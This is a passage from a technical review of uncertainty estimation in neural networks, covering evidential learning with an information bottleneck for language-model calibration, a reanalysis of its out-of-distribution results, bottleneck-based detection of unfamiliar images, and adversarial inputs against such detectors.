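| Llama3-8B | IB-EDL | 87.7 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 87.5 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Evidential | 87.2 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | IB-EDL | 87.7 | 4.0 |

IB-EDL greatly reduced the calibration error without lowering average accuracy. It was also nearly as fast as the ordinary model, processing 68 questions per second compared with 70. An ensemble of three processed 26.

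The benefit did not extend to calibration with noisy labels. When Li and colleagues randomly changed 30% of the training labels, Llama3-8B's average ECE was 17.3% with IB-EDL, worse than the 11.6% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was 78.9% with ordinary training, 83.5% with evidential training and 83.8% with IB-EDL, so nearly all of the accuracy gain on this model came from the evidential loss rather than the bottleneck.

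Li and colleagues did not report how well either score ranks wrong answers above right ones, which good calibration does not guarantee.

### Rechecking the language-model results

Li and colleagues also reported strong OOD detection. They trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and treated questions from other datasets as unfamiliar. With Llama3-8B, IB-EDL's vacuity reached an AUROC of 0.926 on ARC-Challenge and 0.948 on ARC-Easy, two other sets of science questions.

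An error in the evaluation produced much of this apparent success. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that the released code scored the ARC questions as if they had five options, although 99.5% of them have four, like the OpenBookQA questions. Vacuity is C/S, so if S stays at 20, changing C from 4 to 5 raises vacuity from 0.20 to 0.25 without any change in the model's evidence. In the released code, the extra option also added its own evidence and lowered the highest probability.

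McNamara retrained the models with the released code and scored the same predictions both ways. The table gives the AUROC for vacuity. The original code used four options for the mathematics questions. CommonsenseQA has five, so McNamara matched the number by leaving out questions whose correct answer was the fifth.

| Unfamiliar questions | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options | Evidential, four options |
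|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.601 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.546 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.650 |
| Mathematics | – | 0.865 | 0.918 |

With the correct number of options, vacuity detects the three similar datasets only weakly. It works better on mathematics, which differs more from the training questions, but the bottleneck reduced its performance there. In McNamara's independent implementation, IB-EDL also scored lower on mathematics than ordinary evidential training (0.723 against 0.898). Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

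McNamara did reproduce the calibration gain, though it was smaller. On OpenBookQA, Li and colleagues reported an ECE of 2.3% for IB-EDL and 8.3% for evidential training. McNamara obtained 3.1% and 4.3%, respectively, with the released code, and 2.8% and 4.1% with the independent implementation.

Li and colleagues did not compare IB-EDL with temperature scaling. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the IB-EDL study, compared them on the same six datasets with another language model, Qwen2-7B. The ordinary model had an average ECE of 8.7%. IB-EDL reduced this to 5.1% and temperature scaling to 3.2%, with average accuracy almost the same. Temperature scaling was better on five of the six datasets.

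Applying temperature scaling to IB-EDL as well changed its log loss by at most 0.014, which suggests that the bottleneck had already softened the probabilities by about the right amount. Adding the logits of a second, smaller language model reduced the log loss by up to 0.064. The second model therefore contributed information that rescaling could not, but it also has to be run.

### Whether evidence measures epistemic uncertainty

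Supporters of evidential learning interpret low total evidence as epistemic uncertainty. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), for example, uses this interpretation to weigh conflicting documents retrieved by a language model. If the interpretation is correct, vacuity should fall as a model is trained on more relevant data and rise on inputs its training did not cover.

The training loss does not guarantee that the scores predict either mistakes or unfamiliar inputs. The loss is an average over examples, so multiplying the number of examples without changing their proportions does not change the amount of evidence that minimises it. In IB-EDL, changing β can also raise or lower the evidence without any new data. McNamara cites an argument by Shen and colleagues that evidential learning may not capture epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense at all, but may still succeed in applications.

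*Evidential Transformation Network*, which proposes its own evidential method, acknowledges the same concern. It reports that multiplying a trained model's logits by a single number was often enough to make them usable as Dirichlet parameters, and suggests that this may reflect a limitation of current evidential training.

Davies, Cerutti and colleagues argue in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) that the evidential score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. They trace its signal to a bias related to misclassification, which they suspect is caused by the KL penalty on wrong-class evidence. Such a score might still help predict mistakes, but a high value would not show whether the input was unfamiliar or merely ambiguous.

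*Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) proposes training a classifier for the class probabilities and a separate density model for the inputs, then scaling the evidence by the density. The evidence also grows in proportion to the number of training examples, as it must to represent epistemic uncertainty. The paper reports better calibration and OOD detection than standard evidential learning on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the method still needs only a single run per input.

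## When the penalty helps out-of-distribution detection

Tests of VIB on unfamiliar inputs have produced opposite results. On FashionMNIST in 2018, VIB's rate was better than an ordinary network's entropy at detecting each of the four kinds of unfamiliar image. Apostolopoulou and colleagues compared eight methods on CIFAR-10 in 2024, and VIB came last. The table shows how the two studies differ. For each study, it uses the test in which the unfamiliar images came from a clearly different dataset.

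| | FashionMNIST, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 3 | 8 |
| Gaussians in r(z) | 200 | 10 |
| Score | Rate | Not stated |
| Unfamiliar images | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
| AUROC of ordinary network | 0.732 | 0.956 |
| AUROC of VIB | 0.927 | 0.715 |

On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, VIB had an AUROC of 0.663 and the ordinary network 0.892.

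The baselines account for part of the conflict. The ordinary network was weak in 2018, so VIB could beat it with a lower AUROC than the ordinary network reached in 2024. But VIB's AUROC was also much lower on CIFAR-10 and varied widely between training runs. On house numbers, the paper reports a margin of ±0.081 over ten runs for VIB, compared with ±0.004 for the ordinary network.

### Possible causes of the CIFAR-10 result

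CIFAR-10's colour photographs vary far more than FashionMNIST's small greyscale images of clothes, and Apostolopoulou and colleagues argue that earlier bottleneck methods cannot represent such data well enough. Good detection is still possible with CIFAR-10, since DAB did well on the same test with a related penalty. Training the 2018 design on CIFAR-10 and the 2024 design on FashionMNIST would separate the effect of the data from that of the design.

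The choice of unfamiliar images could matter too. In the experiments on layer depth, densities from shallow layers of a CIFAR-10 network ranked house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, but they worked well when the network was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. If VIB has the same problem, it should also do much better with that second pairing.

DAB's AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.748 with two features to 0.974 with four and 0.986 with eight, so eight features are not too many in themselves. But more features make r(z) harder to fit. A Gaussian with correlated features has 9 parameters for three features and 44 for eight. The 2018 mixture had about 1,800 parameters for three features, whereas ten Gaussians of the same kind have 440 for eight. An experiment could separate the effects of feature count and mixture size by varying each while keeping the other fixed.

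Both studies used mixtures, so a single Gaussian does not explain the poor result. The single-Gaussian version of DAB did better on CIFAR-10. It closed about four fifths of VIB's gap to the ordinary network on house numbers, but only about a third on CIFAR-100.

More components should help if training fits them well. They helped in DAB, where five codes gave 0.968 and 0.912. Apostolopoulou and colleagues found that the components of VIB's mixture each represented test images of different classes, while DAB's ten codes mostly represented one class each. They attribute the difference to training VIB's mixture by gradient descent.

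This explanation is incomplete, because the CIFAR-10 version of DAB also moves the means of its codes by gradient descent and uses a direct formula only for the covariances. DAB differs from the mixture because it uses an image's whole feature distribution to assign the image to codes, and it updates the codes separately from the encoder. The learning rate may also have contributed. It was 0.1 for the means of DAB's codes but 0.001 for the single Gaussian, and the paper gives no separate value for the mixture.

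One could test the fit with little compute by freezing the trained VIB encoder, fitting a new mixture to its training features, as Fischer did for CEB, and recomputing the rate. A large improvement in AUROC would show that r(z) had fit the features poorly. If the AUROC stayed low even with a good fit, the encoder must be placing house numbers among the CIFAR-10 features.

The paper also lists 72 fewer trainable parameters for VIB than for DAB, which is the difference between learning ten eight-number means and learning one. The VIB count and the 95.9% accuracy listed beside it may therefore come from the single-Gaussian version. If so, the accuracy of the network with the mixture is unknown.

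Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained VIB with one feature sample per image. The rate has no closed form when r(z) is a mixture, so a single sample gives a noisy estimate of it. The term log p(z|x) alone has a standard deviation of √(d/2) nats for d features, which is 1.2 nats for three features and 2 for eight.

The same noise would harm detection if it entered the final score. Suppose the rates for familiar and unfamiliar images are normally distributed, with means 4 nats apart and a standard deviation of 2 nats in each group. The AUROC is then 0.92 with exact rates and 0.84 if each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 nats. Scoring one trained network with 1, 30 and 1,000 samples would show this effect. Testing whether the noise also harms training would require training new networks with more samples.

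The paper does not state the weight β used for VIB. An unsuitable value could explain much of the gap, since DAB became much worse on CIFAR-100 when β was a tenth of its usual value. Too large a β can be just as harmful, as Fischer's results on random noise showed. Varying β for VIB with everything else fixed would settle how much of the gap it explains.

The paper also does not say whether VIB's AUROC was computed from the rate or the entropy. For DAB, it reports both kinds of score from the same network. The entropy had AUROCs of 0.964 on house numbers and 0.891 on CIFAR-100, which were lower than those for the distance from the codebook but close to the ordinary network's. An accurate VIB classifier would probably have a similarly useful entropy, which suggests that the 0.715 was computed from the rate. Publishing both scores for VIB would show whether the whole network fails or only its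 comparison with r(z).

The group that proposed DAB also ran the VIB baseline and had more reason to tune its own method. But *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019), from a different group, reports a similar weakness. Cvitkovic and Koliander trained a 20-layer residual network with VIB on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using four values of β from 0 to 10⁻³. When they used the rate to detect images of house numbers, its AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.59. These networks classified only 66–68% of test images correctly, which made the test harder on VIB, and this group was also proposing a rival method. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of tuning runs and would preferably be run by a group with no method in the test.

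Of these explanations, a poor fit between the reference distribution r(z) and the features has the most direct support, because changing r(z) had a large effect within one study. However, the learning rate also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shape of r(z).

### The conditions for success

The VIB loss lowers the rate on training inputs, and no term raises it anywhere else. Consider an unfamiliar input u with rate R(u). A training step with a small learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇J, so the rate of u changes by approximately

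ΔR(u) ≈ −η ∇R(u) · ∇J

If the network responds to u much as it does to training inputs, the two gradients tend to point in similar directions. The step that lowers the training rates then lowers R(u) as well.

The penalty can indirectly help detect out-of-distribution inputs. Because the density r(z) has to integrate to 1, it can rise around the training features only by falling elsewhere. But this helps only if the features of out-of-distribution inputs land elsewhere, and the loss does not ensure that they do.

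Splitting the rate into two parts makes the requirements clearer:

R(x) = E_z[−log r(z)] − h(x)

The first part measures how unlikely the input's features are under r(z), and h(x) is the entropy of its feature distribution. An unfamiliar input u has a higher rate than a familiar input a only if the first part rises by more than the entropy does:

E_u[−log r(z)] − E_a[−log r(z)] > h(u) − h(a)

Detection therefore depends on three conditions:

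1. The change must survive in the features. After feature collapse, both sides of the inequality are zero, and the rate cannot separate the inputs.
2. r(z) must fit the features of familiar inputs closely. If r(z) has the same density over the familiar features and over an empty region beside them, an input that lands in the empty region looks no less likely than a familiar one.
3. Unfamiliar inputs must land where r(z) is low enough to outweigh any extra noise. For example, if the encoder doubles the standard deviation of all eight features, the entropy rises by 5.5 nats, and the average log density has to fall by more than that.

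The second condition must also hold for new images of classes seen in training. In DAB, every code represented training images of only one class, but some test images of cats were closest to a code that mostly represented dogs. A reference distribution that fits the training features too tightly will flag such images as unfamiliar.

The penalty helps with the second condition when it makes the training features easier to describe. In DAB's experiments, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.922 to 0.756. In the paper's version of the loss, α also multiplies the distance penalty, so this change made that penalty ten times weaker. A tenfold reduction in β, which also weakened the pull towards the codes, had a similar result. The drop may therefore come from the weaker penalty rather than from assigning images too evenly among the codes.

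Some evidence suggests that a good description of the features can matter more than compression itself. Cvitkovic and Koliander's own method measures information in noise-free features with a quantity that stays finite:

C(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) − E[log J_f(X)]

Here H is the entropy of the features and J_f measures how much the network f stretches or shrinks volumes near an input. The method adds β times this quantity to the classification loss. The entropy term favours compact features, and the other term favours features that respond to changes in the input. Like the invertible networks described earlier, the method is a generative classifier. A low density under every class signals an unfamiliar input.

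This method detected house numbers at least as well as VIB and ordinary training. But it did about equally well with β = 0, which removes the penalty. Cvitkovic and Koliander conclude that the class distributions, rather than the information penalty, may explain this performance.

### Keeping the discarded detail separately

A network can meet the first condition without giving up compression if it stores the remaining detail in a second set of features. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, call these nuisance features Z_n. Their objective is

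maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − I(Z_n;Y) + α I(X;Z,Z_n)

The first two terms are the ordinary bottleneck. The third removes label information from the nuisance features Z_n, and the last encourages Z and Z_n together to retain enough information to rebuild the input. In the crockery example, Z would record the shape and Z_n the surface, so the fur on the cup could still show up in Z_n.

Jeong and colleagues compute both sets of features in their convolutional networks from the means and variances of activations at several layers, because fine detail may be available only in the early layers. On OBJECTS, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, they report an average AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.784 for the best earlier method. This gain cannot be attributed to the nuisance features alone, because the method also changes the architecture and adds adversarial training losses.

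Their tests of plain VIB measured accuracy on altered images rather than detection, and VIB made little difference. It lowered the average error from 16.0% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and similar corruptions, but raised it from 41.3% to 42.2% on CIFAR-100. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Kolchinsky and colleagues' squared penalty gave an error of 15.5%, and the full nuisance method gave 12.3%.

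### Near and far inputs

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in content, layout and texture, so some of these differences probably survive in the features. The main risk with inputs this different is that their features still land in a dense part of r(z). In the 2019 test with the lowest AUROC, 0.32, the rate usually ranked house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, as the shallow-layer densities did. Fischer's tests on random noise, which VIB barely detected at β = 0.5, also show that a large difference in the input does not guarantee detection.

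The first two conditions are harder to meet for near inputs. A pickup truck from CIFAR-100 has wheels, windows and a cab like the trucks in CIFAR-10, so a classifier trained to recognise trucks is likely to respond to those parts. If the encoding keeps only a small difference between the pickup and the CIFAR-10 trucks, r(z) has to match the distribution of training features closely to reveal it. This is consistent with DAB's poor result on CIFAR-100 with a single code.

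In DAB's feature space, correctly classified test images lay closest to the codebook, followed by misclassified test images, CIFAR-100 images and images of house numbers. This order suits a single warning score. It also means that a threshold low enough to catch most near out-of-distribution inputs will tend to flag in-distribution images that are hard to classify.

Some near inputs, like the mirrored T-shirts in the 2018 experiment, do not call for detection at all.

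### Making familiarity the target

VIB keeps the information that predicts an input's class. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) extend a method from their 2025 conference paper. This method instead keeps the information that predicts whether an input is familiar, using a variable Y that is 0 for familiar inputs and 1 for unfamiliar ones.

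The method starts with the features Z of a network that someone has already trained and turns them into new features Z̃. It chooses the conversion p(z̃|z) to minimise

L = −D + α [I(Z;Z̃) − β I(Z̃;Y)]

where D measures how far apart the new features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are:

D = KL(p(z̃|1) ‖ p(z̃|0)) + KL(p(z̃|0) ‖ p(z̃|1))

The bottleneck term in brackets favours simple features that still show whether an input is familiar. A larger α strengthens the whole term, while a larger β puts more weight on keeping information about familiarity. Unlike VIB's loss, this loss directly rewards features that differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

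A simple case shows why the loss needs the bottleneck. Suppose the old feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with means one unit apart, and the new feature is W times the old one plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

D = W² / (1 + W²) and I(Z;Z̃) = ½ log(1 + W²)

where the second formula treats the old feature as a single Gaussian. Increasing W from 1 to 3 raises D from 0.5 to 0.9 but raises the retained information from 0.35 to 1.15 nats. D keeps growing towards 1 without ever reaching it, so without the bottleneck there is no best value of W. The bottleneck makes very large values too costly.

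Solving the general problem requires assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. Mondal and colleagues treat each feature separately and assume it has a Gaussian distribution over familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, they try three distributions: another Gaussian, a Laplace distribution (which produces more extreme values), and a variant of the inverse Gaussian that puts most of its mass away from the familiar values.

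The best conversion depends on what is assumed about the unfamiliar data. With a strong bottleneck, the output of all three versions levels off for large feature values, much like that of ReAct, an earlier method which clips large values. The Laplace and inverse Gaussian versions also set small values to zero, as some other methods do. With a weak bottleneck, the output can fall again when the original feature is very large. The theory thus explains several existing rules as responses to different kinds of unfamiliar data.

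Since the real distribution is unknown, Mondal and colleagues approximate all these shapes with one function made of three straight segments:

f(z) = a + (b − a)z/z₁ for 0 ≤ z < z₁

f(z) = c + m₁(z − z₁) for z₁ ≤ z < z₂

f(z) = c + m₁(z₂ − z₁) + m₂(z − z₂) for z ≥ z₂

The function may jump upwards from b to c at z₁. For example, with a = b = 0, z₁ = c = 0.5, z₂ = 2, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0, it turns feature values of 0.2, 1 and 5 into 0, 1 and 2. The network's original last layer converts the new features into logits, whose energy is the uncertainty score. The extra computation takes microseconds per image.

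The table compares this function with the energy of the unmodified features on OpenOOD, a standard collection of detection tests. The figures are average AUROCs, and more than twenty methods are ranked by their average over all near and far datasets.

| Training data | Near, energy | Near, new function | Far, energy | Far, new function | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.876 | 0.895 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 3 |
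| CIFAR-100 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.798 | 0.805 | 3 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.938 | 2 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.895 | 0.962 | 1 |

No other method was in the top three on all four. The gains are small on the near out-of-distribution tests, as expected from the first condition, because the function only reshapes existing features.

Mondal and colleagues needed some unfamiliar data in advance, because they chose the function's seven parameters by maximising the AUROC on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar validation images. Following OpenOOD's rules, they took the unfamiliar ones from collections that also supply some of the test sets. But the method also worked on another ImageNet benchmark when the only unfamiliar images used for tuning were random noise. There it raised a 50-layer residual network's average AUROC from 0.810 to 0.894, slightly below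 the 0.902 of a method that prunes and rescales intermediate features.

The benchmarks do not test the bottleneck directly. The theory suggested the shape of the function, but the final parameters come from a search for high AUROC, not from minimising L. Someone could reach the same function by trial and error. A direct test would compute the conversion from the full loss with and without the bottleneck term and compare the two on the same images.

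### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker can look for inputs that break these conditions. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify it. In 2018, Alemi and colleagues listed robustness to such examples among VIB's demonstrated abilities, citing earlier work. VIB could plausibly provide this robustness because its decoder has learned to tolerate noisy features, so a small change in the image may matter less. Fischer also found that the rate of a mildly compressed VIB network detected altered clothing pictures perfectly.

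Resisting an attack and detecting it are different abilities. A network resists if its prediction stays correct, and it detects the attack if its score rises. Neither result carries over automatically to an attacker who knows how the score works. Such an attacker can choose a wrong class t and search for a small change δ that minimises

−log q(t|x + δ) + λ R(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here q(t|x + δ) is the probability the network gives to t, and ε limits the size of the change. The first term produces the mistake, while the second keeps the rate low. Both terms are differentiable, so the attacker can use the same kind of gradient descent that trained the network. A detector that catches changes designed only to fool the classifier may fail against this attack.

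VIB's random features can also make a model look more robust than it is. The gradient from a single feature sample may point in a poor direction, so that an attack fails even though a harmful change to the input exists. Averaging the gradient over many samples reduces this problem. Convincing tests of VIB therefore need attacks that average over its noise and account for the detection score.

The noise provides no guarantee by itself, because VIB adds it after the encoder. If the encoder moves a feature's mean by K units for each unit of change in the image, a change of size ε can move the mean by Kε/σ standard deviations of the noise. The loss discourages large means but doesn't limit how steeply they change between images, so K can be large.

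Randomised smoothing adds noise to the image instead, classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel and the winning class has probability p above one half, no change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that length is 0.64.

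Jeong and colleagues applied this procedure to their nuisance method and report better certified robustness. The smoothing provides the guarantee, but features that tolerate noise can extend that guarantee by increasing p. Jeong and colleagues also point out that training directly on adversarial examples often harms accuracy, robustness to ordinary corruption and uncertainty estimates, so success against one kind of change does not imply success against another.

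Mondal and colleagues tested detection on attacked ImageNet images. Their function had an AUROC of 0.867 for images from AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, but only 0.621 for images from projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps. Softmax confidence after temperature scaling scored slightly higher on both, at 0.879 and 0.634, and had the highest average over all eight shifts in the benchmark, at 0.717 against 0.712 for their function. The attacked images were fixed in advance, so these results do not show how well detection works against an attacker who adapts to the detector.
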